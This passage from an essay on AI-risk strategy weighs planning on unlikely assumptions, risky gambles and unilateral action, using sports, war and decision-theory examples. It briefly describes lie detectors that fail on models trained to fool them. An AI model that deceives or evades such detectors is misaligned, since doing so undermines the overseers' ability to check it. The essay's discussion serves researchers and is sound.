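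| The step it serves | "Making AI more trustworthy" | Checking a model before a company lets it edit its own training code |

Both detectors catch 95% of ordinary lies but do little better than chance on models trained to fool them. Hana publishes the 95% result, mentions the other result in her last paragraph, and starts on a version for more languages. Ruth makes her second attempt, fails again, and drops the project. She publishes the failure so that no company relies on the detector for the check she had in mind.

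Before the results came in, an outsider could hardly have told Hana's work from Ruth's. Hana's paper may still be useful, perhaps even to someone working on Ruth's problem, and Ruth may be wrong that companies would have used such a check. The tests are for evaluating how each of them chose, not for predicting whose work will matter more. Hana could keep her project with a clear conscience if she told her funder that she likes it and doesn't want to work on models that fool detectors. The funder would then know that the harder problem still needed someone to work on it.

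## Planning on an unlikely assumption

Carol, the researcher who stopped working on tampering, assumed that the sensors were reliable because it made her problem easier. Other AI risk workers have a more respectable-sounding reason for adopting an unlikely assumption: if it is false, nothing they do will matter anyway. Take some assumption A, for instance that governments will agree to stop training more capable models. The argument then goes:

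1. If A is false, everyone dies whatever I do.
2. So my choice makes a difference only if A is true.
3. So I should plan as if A were true.

People who reason this way don't have to believe A. They may put it at 1% and still build a career on it.

### When the argument works

The expected value of any act has two parts:

value of act = P(A) × value if A is true + P(not A) × value if A is false

If every act has the same expected value when assumption A is false, the best act is whichever does best when A is true, however unlikely A is. The probability of A scales the differences between acts equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. This assumes that no act changes the probability of A. Decision theorists call the underlying rule the sure-thing principle, and few of them object to it.

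The first premise is usually the false one. "Whatever I do" means that no available act makes any difference when A is false, but people tend to say it when they mean that no act makes much difference. Suppose A has a 5% chance of being true. A specialised project would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points if A is true and do nothing otherwise. Ordinary safety work would raise it by only 1 point if A is true. If ordinary work achieves nothing when A is false, the specialised project is ten times as good. But if ordinary work adds half a point when A is false, it is the better choice, raising the overall chance of survival by 0.525 points against 0.5. Someone who treats that half point as zero because "we're all dead anyway" will choose the worse project.

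A safer method is to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much one could achieve in it, then multiply the two. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends this for deciding whether to prepare for fast or slow AI progress, and calls the second quantity "leverage". A planner who does this may still choose to work on an unlikely scenario, but she has to account for how unlikely it is.

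### Yudkowsky's objections

In Yudkowsky's 2022 post, an imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world. There are good arguments that it will fail, but he wants to act as if it will work, because if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky tells him not to, partly because people rarely make such an assumption only once. Each time they run into another unpleasant fact, they say they may as well assume it isn't true. Yudkowsky writes that if the argument ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it exactly once.

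Suppose Nora is designing a test for whether a model plans to deceive people. Over two years she learns that AI progress may be too fast for her to finish, that companies may refuse her access to their best models, that the models may not store plans in a form she can read, and that a company may release a model that fails her test. Each time, she assumes she won't have that problem. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.16%, or 1 in 625. The last column below is based on her test adding 10 percentage points to the chance of survival if all her assumptions are true, and nothing otherwise.

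| Assumptions so far | Chance that all are true | What the test adds to the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2 points |
| 2 | 4% | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.08 points |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.016 points |

Nora has a very good project after the first assumption, but by the fourth she would do more good with any project that reliably adds 0.02 points. No single step felt reckless because she accepted odds of one in five each time.

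Nora's assumptions might not be independent. A government that slows AI down might also force companies to open their models to outsiders. If the first assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each later one has a 60% chance if the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 4.3%. That is 27 times the 0.16% she would get by treating them as four independent 20% chances. Multiplying the separate chances is therefore only a rough check, and she needs to have kept a list of her assumptions to do it.

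Yudkowsky had already written about this habit in the MIRI dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a company that makes drones for buying and selling goods in poor countries. Coral, a security expert, explains that the man in charge will almost certainly fail to make them secure. Amber then proposes to assume that everything Coral has said is false, since she can't win if it's true. Coral asks whether she says this often, and Amber replies that she does whenever victory seems unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine somebody doing it once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness".

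Yudkowsky's main objection is that people who have spent years counting on one particular piece of luck are badly placed to notice a different one. He expects that if humanity survives, the pessimists will have been wrong about something in a way nobody predicted, and some people will have been ready to take advantage. Those people would need resources and an accurate view of their situation.

General preparation is plausibly better than preparing for one lucky surprise if many such surprises are possible. Suppose fifty different surprises could each save humanity, and each has a 0.1% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is then about 5%. Even if general preparation makes a worker only a tenth as useful as a specialist who prepared for the surprise that happens, it is worth about five times as much as preparing for a single one. With only two or three possible surprises, specializing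 would be better. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

Yudkowsky also doubts that clever schemes would work even if their assumptions were true. He says that in an unfamiliar and complicated field, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has almost none, and one that seems certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance. These figures are only his impressions, but if someone keeps a plan by refusing to consider objections, the plan is probably worse than it looks.

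This is also why he thinks such schemes usually do harm. An inventor who answers every criticism with "otherwise we're doomed" cannot learn that the scheme would make things worse. Even a harmless scheme takes people and money away from work that could help if the assumption is false. Both objections deny the first premise, because they imply that what people do when A is false still matters.

### What an out is in a card game

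Card players use the same argument, and for them it often works. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Magic: The Gathering, gives the example of a player who is losing and can come back only by drawing one particular card, which clears the table of creatures. She could make ordinary sensible moves, or she could play to her out by holding a creature back and protecting her remaining life points, so that she is in the strongest position if the card comes. She gives up nothing by preparing this way, because without the card she loses either way, and with it she will probably win if she has prepared and probably still lose if she hasn't.

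The first premise holds here because the rules of the game count a heavy defeat the same as a narrow one. The player also knows which cards she put in her deck. Even so, the advice gets harder to follow when she has more than one out, since she must weigh their odds and look for a move that keeps them open.

Jeffrey Ladish applied the idea to AI risk in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He thought he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy, but found his own name for it more motivating. He also warned that the world is more complicated than Magic, so playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as talented researchers or policies that would give people more time.

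### Conditions that any plan must meet

Ladish knew his advice might encourage the habit Yudkowsky had criticised, so he distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work for humanity to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks people may reasonably pick one of these and work on it, even if the others probably won't happen in time.

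Suppose survival requires a reliable test for deceptive models, companies that act on the results, and governments that stop anyone who doesn't. If each has an independent 20% chance, the chance of survival is 0.8%. A researcher who raises the chance of a reliable test to 40% doubles the total to 1.6%. She doesn't need to assume that companies and governments will do their part, because the calculation already gives each only a 20% chance of doing so.

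Ladish's distinction also repairs the argument. If survival requires companies to act on test results, then everyone dies if they don't, however the test is designed. A researcher therefore loses nothing by designing her test for companies that will act on the results. Similarly, Nora could plan on all four of her assumptions if survival required all four. Her mistake was to assume whatever her own project needed without checking whether other people's plans needed it too.

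She could check by asking whether humanity would still have a chance if the assumption were false. If she assumes that models store their plans in readable form because her test requires it, the answer is yes, since somebody might find another way to catch a deceptive model, or governments might stop companies from building one. That assumption is convenient for her. If she assumes that nobody will build an uncontrollable AI before someone learns how to control it, the answer is much closer to no.

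People will disagree about what is essential. Many AI risk workers would say that any good outcome requires solving alignment, but a lasting ban on advanced AI might also keep people alive. A researcher who has spent ten years on one approach can easily persuade herself that every successful plan depends on it. Ladish's distinction is sound, but applying it relies on the judgement of people who have a stake in the answer. Ladish was more modest about his own work, telling commenters that he knew of no outs at the time, but thought he knew some things that outs might require and was working on those.

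### Outs that nobody has noticed

The most upsetting possibility for someone playing to an out is that she destroys a better one. A commenter under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* noted that AI risk workers, unlike Magic players, don't know what their outs are. A worker may be wrong that her plan is an out at all, and the outs she can think of may be a small fraction of those that exist. Playing to the outs she knows about feels the same to her whether or not she has missed others.

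An adviser might believe that humanity's only hope is for a government to take over the leading AI company and continue its research in secret. If she gets her way, outside researchers will lose access to the models they were studying, even though one of them might have been a year from a method that worked. She will have sacrificed that work without deciding to, because she never asked whether anyone else had a chance and assumed without noticing that nobody did.

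Another commenter thought people should drop the slogan. One of a losing player's outs may be that the next few turns go better than she expects. If so, she should mostly make ordinary good moves, because a sacrifice for one special card would waste that luck. AI risk workers have a similar out, since their forecasts could be too gloomy. In that case, ordinary careful work may succeed and desperate measures may spoil it.

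Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find, but said that people who survive will probably have found some and played to them. He was more worried about a shortage of plans than about dangerous ones, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing so often that every plan would fail. The first commenter replied that causing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few bad plans can outweigh many good ones. If 95 people each add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of survival and 5 people each subtract 0.5, the chance falls by about 1.5 percentage points overall.

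People may also undo each other's work even when each person's plan is sensible. A third commenter on Ladish's post imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to be "often at cross-purposes". One person might assume nobody can stop the race and help the most careful AI company get ahead. Another might assume governments can stop the race and lobby to shut that company down. Either plan could help if its assumption were true, but the two largely cancel out.

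This is a serious problem for lobbying, fundraising and anything else that changes the situation for everyone. It matters much less for research, because researchers who pursue different theories seldom interfere with each other. A worker who can't tell which outs are real could therefore favour projects that do some good in many scenarios and little harm in the rest. One commenter compared this to tidying a program's code when you don't know where the bugs are.

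### Research that needs AI progress to be slow

Some research will help only if AI takes longer to arrive than the researcher expects. An extreme example is reprogenetics, which means technologies for choosing or changing the genes of future children. *FAQ*, an August 2026 essay, defends reprogenetics, and its author hopes that some of these children would grow up to be brilliant enough to solve alignment or find another way to prevent extinction. But the author admits that this is almost useless if AGI (artificial general intelligence) comes within 15 years. In the essay, AGI means an AI likely to take over the world soon after someone creates it. According to a comment under *New cause area*, another post on raising human intelligence, a child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years.

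The essay's author doesn't tell readers to assume that they have the time. Instead, *FAQ* estimates what the work is worth when they probably don't. If a project saves the world in year 40 instead of year 50, it prevents the catastrophe in just those cases where AGI would have arrived in between. With a constant yearly chance h that AGI arrives, the probability of this is:

(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

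The first two rows below use the essay's own values for h, and the third applies the same formula to someone more pessimistic.

| Chance of AGI each year | Even odds that it has arrived by | Chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 5.2% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.0% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.01% |

One percentage point of survival is a huge benefit, so someone who expects AGI within seven years can still have a reason to work on something that takes forty, as the second row shows. But that is the benefit if a whole field brings the rescue forward by ten years and the rescue works. Raising the yearly chance of AGI from 10% to 20% also makes the research about 80 times less valuable. Few people can say with confidence which number is closer to their real view, and a researcher who loves genetics has a motive to settle on 10%.

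The yearly chance of AGI may also not be constant. If AGI hasn't arrived in ten years, that may be because today's methods have stalled, in which case the yearly chance would fall and slow research would be worth more than the table suggests. But the research could also do harm. A commenter on *FAQ* objected that society has a terrible record with eugenics, and that changing many genes at once could have side effects that take decades to measure. The author answers that parents would choose for themselves, which is the opposite of eugenics. If AI progress is slow, people will have to live with the effects of these genetic changes, whether or not the changes reduce AI risk.

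Some long-term research could be useful even if AI progress is fast. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, suggests that people could hand an unfinished theory to AI systems capable of completing it. Without that theory, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. One commenter agreed, and added that people often treat the outcome they consider most likely as if it were certain. Another thought that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on existing models or policy. Nesov's argument applies much more to mathematics than to genetics, because an AI could finish a proof quickly but couldn't make a child grow up sooner.

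The best reason to work on slow scenarios is that other people are neglecting them. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* recommends that some people prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years while others prepare for it within 10. If every worker independently picks the most likely scenario, nobody prepares for the unlikely ones. *FAQ* asks readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up research on human intelligence.

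A simple model shows how much neglect can matter. Suppose that one more person's contribution to a scenario is inversely proportional to the number of people already preparing for it, and that work is otherwise equally useful in both:

value of joining = chance of the scenario / people already working on it

If 1,000 people are preparing for fast progress and 10 for slow progress, a researcher who thinks slow progress has a 10% chance does about 11 times as much good by joining the 10 than by joining the 1,000. The advantage disappears once about 111 people are preparing for slow progress. So working on slow scenarios is a sound division of labour if she has checked who else is doing it, still tells students and funders that she puts the chance at 10%, and doesn't obstruct people who are preparing for fast progress.

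Planning on slow progress becomes an escape when she protects the assumption from evidence. She might stop reading about new models because they upset her, or start telling funders that slow progress has a 50% chance. Suppose an impressive release lowers her honest estimate of that chance from 10% to 2%. If there are still only ten people working on the slow scenario, her work there is worth about twice what it would be elsewhere, according to the model, and she can stay with a clear conscience. If fifty more have joined, she would do about three times as much good by preparing for fast progress, and "we're all dead anyway if progress is fast" would be an excuse to keep the project she likes.

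## When a poor position justifies a bigger gamble

A worker who thinks ordinary work is bound to fail may turn to a plan that will probably fail too but has a small chance of great success. Losing sports teams regularly take such gambles, and they are often right to. Fairly simple mathematics shows when the gamble makes sense and when it is a mistake.

### Why a wider spread helps the side that is behind

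Suppose a plan succeeds only if it scores above 10, and its scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4. To succeed, it must score more than 2.5 standard deviations above average, which happens 0.6% of the time. A riskier plan with the same average but a standard deviation of 5 needs to score only more than 2 standard deviations above average, so its chance of success is 2.3%.

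| Plan | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of scoring above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Risky | 0 | 5 | 2.3% |
| Risky, and worse on average | −3 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Cautious, for a side that is ahead | 12 | 4 | 69% |
| Risky, for a side that is ahead | 12 | 5 | 66% |

In the second row, taking more risk nearly quadruples the chance of success, but it usually lowers the average too. The riskier plan is still better if the average falls by less than 2.5 points, but a fall to −3 eliminates the gain. For a side whose average is already above 10, a wider spread only reduces the chance of success.

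Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, turns this into a rule for choosing tactics in sport. A team should pick whichever tactic gives the highest value of Z:

Z = (own average − opponent's average) / √(own variance + opponent's variance)

When a team is behind, Z is negative, and more variance (the square of the standard deviation) brings it closer to zero. One of Skinner's examples is an American football team that can try a run (3 yards, works 90% of the time), a short pass (10 yards, 25%) or a "Hail Mary", a long, hopeful throw (50 yards, 2%). The table applies his figures to a team that has ten plays left and uses the same kind of play each time.

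| Yards needed | Runs only | Short passes only | Hail Marys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | 75.6% | 18.3% |
| 40 | 0% | 22.4% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 7.8% | 18.3% |

The Hail Mary gains the fewest yards on average, 1 per attempt against 2.7 for a run, but it is the best of the three plays for a team that needs 50 yards. A team that needs only 20 would give up a near-certain success by choosing it.

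Skinner also points out that a team with many plays left should choose the tactic with the best average. The gap between two tactics' expected totals grows in proportion to the number of plays, while the spread in those totals grows only with the square root of that number. Desperate measures therefore make much more sense late in a game than early on.

### Pulling the goalie

A losing ice hockey team can replace its goalie with a sixth attacker, leaving its net empty. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) calculates when a coach should do this, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. With both goalies in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. If one team pulls its goalie, its chance rises to 1.18% and its opponent's to 2.58%.

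Pulling the goalie adds far more to the goals a team can expect to concede than to the goals it can expect to score. But a team that is one goal down gains a lot by scoring and loses almost nothing by conceding, since a two-goal defeat counts the same in the standings as a one-goal defeat. At these rates, pulling the goalie for the last minute raises the chance that the opponent scores next from about 3.8% to 14%, but it also raises the chance that the losing team scores next from about 3.8% to 6.4%.

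Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of a hockey game in ten-second steps, comparing pulling the goalie with keeping him in at each step. They found that a team should pull its goalie with 5:40 left if it is one goal down, 11:40 if two down and 17:50 if three down. Most coaches waited until about a minute was left. The coach can also reverse the gamble, since a team that was two down and scores should put its goalie back in until 5:40 is left.

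Pulling the goalie in hockey increases the risk of losing heavily but reduces the risk of losing the game, so Asness and Brown call it "an insurance move", although people think of it as a desperate risk. For AI, this means a wide spread of results is never a merit in itself. If two plans each add one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival, the bolder one is no better.

The best time to pull the goalie also depends heavily on the estimates. If an extra attacker raises the team's chance of scoring to 0.88% instead of 1.18%, it falls from 5:40 remaining to about 2:30. Most of the earlier papers that Asness and Brown list, several of which used older data, recommend times between about one and a half and four minutes. *Coach Markov Pulls Goalie*, from 2001, gave 8:07 with the puck near the opponent's goal and 5:09 with it near the team's own, and *A Modification to Pull the Goalie*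 later added this kind of detail to the Asness and Brown model. All these papers conclude that coaches wait too long, but their recommended times differ by several minutes, even with thousands of minutes of recorded play.

### When the gambler wins and other people pay

A hockey coach wants the same result as his team, but a political leader who is losing a war may want something different from what the country wants. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models this problem mathematically. Citizens know less than their leader about whether a war was a good idea, so they have to judge the leader by how it turns out. Removing leaders who lose discourages reckless wars, but it can also lead a losing leader to keep fighting when well-informed citizens would stop, because stopping would mean losing office. This is called gambling for resurrection. If the gamble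 works, the leader stays in office. If it fails, the leader loses only the office that stopping would have lost anyway, while other people die in the extra fighting.

Goemans and Fey argue in *Risky but Rational* (2008) that a poor position can justify a bigger gamble even when everybody has the same information. In their model, a leader needs majority support from the people who decide who stays in power. A leader who is doing well avoids risk. When the war is going badly, a small improvement could save the leader's position and a further setback would make little difference, so the leader seeks risk.

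Their main example is Germany at the end of 1916. Its political leaders badly needed a peace good enough to satisfy their supporters, and they launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States did enter, and Germany lost. The model assumes that leaders care only about staying in power, which is surely too simple, but leaders who also care about their country still have an incentive to gamble.

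An AI risk worker could face the same incentive on a smaller scale. Suppose a nonprofit has money for three more months, and its director spends it on a campaign of personal attacks against a senator who opposes regulation. If the campaign forces a hearing, the donors come back. If it backfires, the nonprofit closes, as it would have anyway, but every other safety group also loses access to the senator's office. The director may believe her motive is to prevent extinction. She could test that belief by asking herself whether she would still recommend the campaign if she were going to lose her job either way.

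Her interests are closer to everyone else's than a losing leader's are, because an AI catastrophe would kill her too. And people with a reason to gamble don't always do it. Banks close to failure have a similar incentive, since public guarantees shift part of the loss to other people. But Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, studied two periods that included financial crises, 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, and found that distressed banks on average borrowed less relative to their own capital and reduced observable measures of risk. Regulation and the managers' own interests may partly explain this, but a small nonprofit has no regulator watching how it spends its last three months.

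### Wanting a gamble that doesn't help

The coach and the losing leader both gain something by gambling, but people also seek risk when it gains them nothing. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose, hypothetically, between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble costs 3,200 on average, yet 92% took it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000, although the gamble was worth more on average.

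Nobody in this experiment had to keep the loss below some threshold to avoid ruin, so the mathematics of the losing team doesn't explain the answers. According to prospect theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and a certain loss is painful enough that they will accept a larger expected loss for a chance of avoiding it. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes a second case in which people consistently seek risk, when they have a small chance of a very large prize. A desperate scheme to save the world combines both cases, because it offers a small chance of a very large prize and a chance to avoid a loss that otherwise seems certain.

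Real thresholds affect people too. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, predicted that people who can just meet their basic needs will avoid risk because they could lose what they have, while people below that level will take risks because they have little left to lose. They used surveys of 472 adults in France and Britain, who repeatedly chose between a 50% chance of €800 and a guaranteed amount that varied.

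The researchers found the predicted pattern when they compared people by how insecure they felt about becoming destitute or losing their home or job, but not when they compared them by household income and unavoidable costs. The financial measure may have been too crude to show who was below the threshold, and the choices involved no real money. People may also take risks according to how desperate they feel, and the two measures were only moderately correlated (r = 0.27).

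An AI risk worker who has watched ten years of work come to nothing could easily feel further behind than she is. Her wish to gamble is therefore poor evidence that gambling would help. She should write down her estimates of humanity's chance of survival with the gamble and without it. If the gamble lowers that chance from 1% to 0.8%, it is the worse plan, even if not gambling feels like accepting defeat.

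### The break-even point

Let s be the chance that humanity survives if nobody gambles. Now imagine a gamble that saves a share g of the worlds that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and ruins a share d of the worlds that would otherwise survive. It raises the overall chance of survival only if:

g(1 − s) > d × s

The left side is what the gamble adds, and the right side is what it destroys. The adviser's plan for a secret government takeover of the leading AI company might be such a gamble. It might prevent a catastrophe in a few worlds but shut out researchers who were about to succeed in others. Suppose g is 1% and d is 20%.

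| Chance of survival without the gamble | What it adds | What it destroys | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 points | 0.2 points | +0.79 points |
| 4.8% | 0.95 points | 0.95 points | 0 |
| 20% | 0.8 points | 4 points | −3.2 points |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 10 points | −9.5 points |

The break-even point is g / (g + d), or about 4.8% here. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 1% should accept this gamble if she trusts the numbers, because it nearly doubles that chance, but someone who puts it at 20% should do what she can to stop the takeover. They can disagree about whether the takeover helps even if they agree completely about what it would do.

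An error in a pessimist's forecast therefore matters much more for gambles than for ordinary work. If a researcher who is improving a safety test thinks survival has a 1% chance when it really has 20%, her work is still useful. If the adviser makes the same mistake, he lowers the chance of survival by 3.2 percentage points while believing that he has raised it. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that any chance of doom above 1% is enough to settle whether an action helps or harms. That is true of actions that only help, but not of the takeover, which helps when the chance of doom is 99% and harms when it is 80%.

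Well-informed people put the chance of survival on both sides of 4.8%. The five MIRI researchers who put the risk at between 66% and 98% in 2021 implied a chance of survival between 2% and 34%. The takeover would raise that chance by about 0.6 percentage points on the gloomiest estimate and lower it by about 6 points on the most hopeful.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, is more optimistic. In *Success without dignity* (2023) he gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and has no surprising insights. He thinks many ordinary things can improve the odds, not only a miracle. One is a good reputation with regulators, which a reckless gamble could destroy. Some of his optimism rested on the fact that models at the time had had very little reinforcement learning, which he expected to change for the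 worse. Even so, a reader would have to cut his estimate by more than half before the gamble looked worthwhile.

Doubt about one's own forecast counts against the gamble too. The researcher whose model gives a 0.1% chance of survival, but who allows a one in ten chance that the real figure is 50%, has an overall estimate of about 5.1%, which is above the break-even point. If she thinks there is only a one in a hundred chance that she is wrong, her estimate is about 0.6% and the gamble still looks good. To justify the gamble, she has to be nearly certain that anyone more hopeful is mistaken, which is a stronger belief than thinking that doom is the most likely outcome.

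She could also be wrong about g, the share of lost worlds that the plan would save. If g is 0.2% instead of 1%, the break-even point falls to about 1%, and even the person who put the chance of survival at 1% has no reason to gamble. A fivefold overestimate would not be unusual if Yudkowsky is right about how badly people overrate their own rescue plans.

### How AI risk differs from hockey

Asness and Brown could estimate the equivalents of g and d because teams had played more than 2,200 minutes with an empty net that season. AI risk workers have no comparable data, because nobody has observed other civilisations trying to survive advanced AI. *Our work is low skill expression* compares the situation with poker, in which luck swamps skill until a player has played about 100,000 hands. Humanity gets only one attempt. AI risk workers also disagree about whether they are behind at all, whereas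 a coach knows exactly how many goals his team needs.

A hockey coach also knows when the game will end, so he can tell that he should pull his goalie with 5:40 left but not with 5:50 left. AI risk workers don't know how much time they have. Suppose a worker expects a catastrophe within two years and sacrifices the field's reputation for one dramatic appeal. If there were actually ten years, she has given up eight in which trust and steady progress would have been worth more. Waiting would also have given her a chance to notice a way to succeed that she had missed. Some gambles even shorten the time available, for instance by alarming a rival government into speeding up its own research.

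A hockey loss can't get worse in any way that matters, but an AI catastrophe is worse if it kills people sooner. People who say "we're all dead anyway" usually overlook this. When the chance of survival is 1%, the takeover adds 0.79 percentage points to it. If survival would give the average person alive today another 40 years, that increase is worth about four months per person. But if a failed takeover also brings the catastrophe forward by six months, people alive today lose more than they gain. Someone who cares mostly about future generations might still accept the trade, but she would be giving up months of other people's lives to make it.

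The formula also treats every surviving world as equally good, as a losing team can treat every tied score. But a takeover might keep people alive under a permanent dictatorship, which many would count as another way of losing.

Finally, a hockey team has one coach who decides when to pull the goalie, but nobody has the authority to decide when humanity should take a similar gamble, and the damage adds up if several people separately decide that now is the time.

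### Bold plans that can't do much damage

Too much caution is also a mistake. The hockey coaches were too cautious, and Asness and Brown think concern for their reputations was part of the reason. A coach who pulls his goalie at 0–2 with ten minutes left and loses 0–5 gets harsh criticism. One who waits until the final minute and loses 1–2 can say that his players worked hard and were unlucky. People blame coaches for unusual decisions that fail, but mostly put the successes down to luck.

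Researchers and funders may well make the same mistake, although a study of hockey can't show that they do. A funder will have to explain paying for an odd approach to alignment if it produces nothing after three years, but will never have to explain paying for a tenth paper on a popular topic. The odd approach may still be the better grant. Suppose each of a hundred unusual projects has an independent 1% chance of adding one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival, while each of a hundred ordinary projects reliably adds 0.005 points. On average, the unusual projects add 1 point in total and the ordinary ones add half a point. But there is a 37% chance that every unusual project fails, so a funder who chooses them needs to be able to accept that result.

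The case for such projects is much stronger than the case for the takeover because d is so small. If an odd theory of how AI systems form goals turns out to be useless, the world has lost some money and a few years of someone's time. The table gives the break-even point for several combinations of g and d.

| Lost worlds saved (g) | Surviving worlds ruined (d) | The gamble helps if survival is less likely than |
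|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% |

A person who puts survival at 1% and a person who puts it at 60% can both support the project in the last row, though it would save only a tenth as many of the worlds that would otherwise be lost as the takeover would. The project can be a good idea even if pessimists are wrong about the odds. They may be quicker to try it because they have less faith in the ordinary alternatives.

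*Our work is low skill expression* recommends that the field behave like a start-up investor, who backs many strange-looking companies, expects most to fail and relies on a few to pay for the rest. It argues that because nobody can tell which approach is right, the ideas most people find unpromising are probably underfunded. But an investor can lose only the money they put in, so the comparison works for research grants and not for anything that could make the world more dangerous. The essay also suggests committing to bets for many years and ignoring early signs of failure. That is reasonable when early signs mean little, as they often do in theoretical work, but it would have been bad advice for Ruth, whose lie detector failed a direct test twice.

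A lawful plan can still be dangerous. The adviser breaks no law by lobbying for a government takeover, and a company can often release a dangerous model legally. So a worker with a bold idea has to ask how it would affect the worlds that would otherwise turn out fine. If she leaves a secure job to spend two years' savings on a method nobody will fund, she barely affects those worlds. If she campaigns openly for an international ban on training more capable models, she might provoke a backlash, but she can watch for one and change her approach.

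Her plan also has to do better than what she would otherwise do. Suppose it has a 1% chance of adding half a point to the chance of survival, and her current job reliably adds 0.002 points. The plan is worth 0.005 points on average, two and a half times as much as the job. If she has overestimated its chance of success by a factor of five, it is worth only 0.001 points, and she should keep the job. Unlike the adviser, she would lose only half the value of her own work if she made that mistake and chose the plan.

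## Acting alone without others' agreement

The adviser who wants a secret government takeover of the leading AI company needs a government to agree, but people can take other bold steps alone. For example, twenty researchers at different companies might each discover the same way to make AI models much more capable. Any of them could publish it in the hope of frightening governments into regulating AI, but careless companies could then copy it. Nobody can take the method back once it is public, so the researcher most willing to publish decides for all twenty.

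### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several people could each take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each judges independently, with some error, whether the step would help. If the step is in fact harmful, and each person has a chance p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one of N people does so is:

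1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose publishing would do harm and each of twenty researchers has a 5% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. It would be 23% with five researchers and over 99% with a hundred.

The average of the twenty opinions would probably be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest one, which tends to be further above the truth the more people there are. This happens even though nobody in the example is selfish, reckless or biased towards publishing. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that the winner may have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

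One real case that Bostrom and colleagues give is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person to do it, and Australians have been trying to control the rabbits ever since.

### How many people should agree first

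Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone would become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. The most obvious way is to share evidence and discuss the decision. This may not settle the matter, and it isn't always possible. The twenty researchers may not know about each other, and asking around could reveal the method.

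A researcher who can't consult anyone can still allow for the curse by asking what publishing would be worth if she were the only one in favour. Suppose publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and each researcher has a 30% chance of judging it good if it is good and a 5% chance if it is bad. A researcher who judges it good, and knows nothing about the others' views, should be 86% confident that she is right. If she learns that the other nineteen all disagree, her confidence should fall to about 2%. Even if she can't ask them, she can learn something from their having had the method for a year and kept quiet. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw in acting alone as such, and that people who allow for it suffer much less.

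The last remedy is to defer to the group when acting while keeping one's own beliefs. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or act on how they think a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research.

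Deference can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it isn't clear the world would be better off if everyone had followed their principle throughout history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission as evidence against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember dissidents who were right more readily than those who did damage. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have counted the many outsiders who would have wanted the leak. And if people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have helped correct that without being a good guide today.

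Using the same invented chances of 30% and 5%, we can calculate how much protection a group gains by requiring more agreement and how many good steps it loses.

| How many of the twenty must think the step is good | Chance that they take a harmful step | Chance that they take a good step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 76% |
| 11 (a majority) | Almost none | 1.7% |

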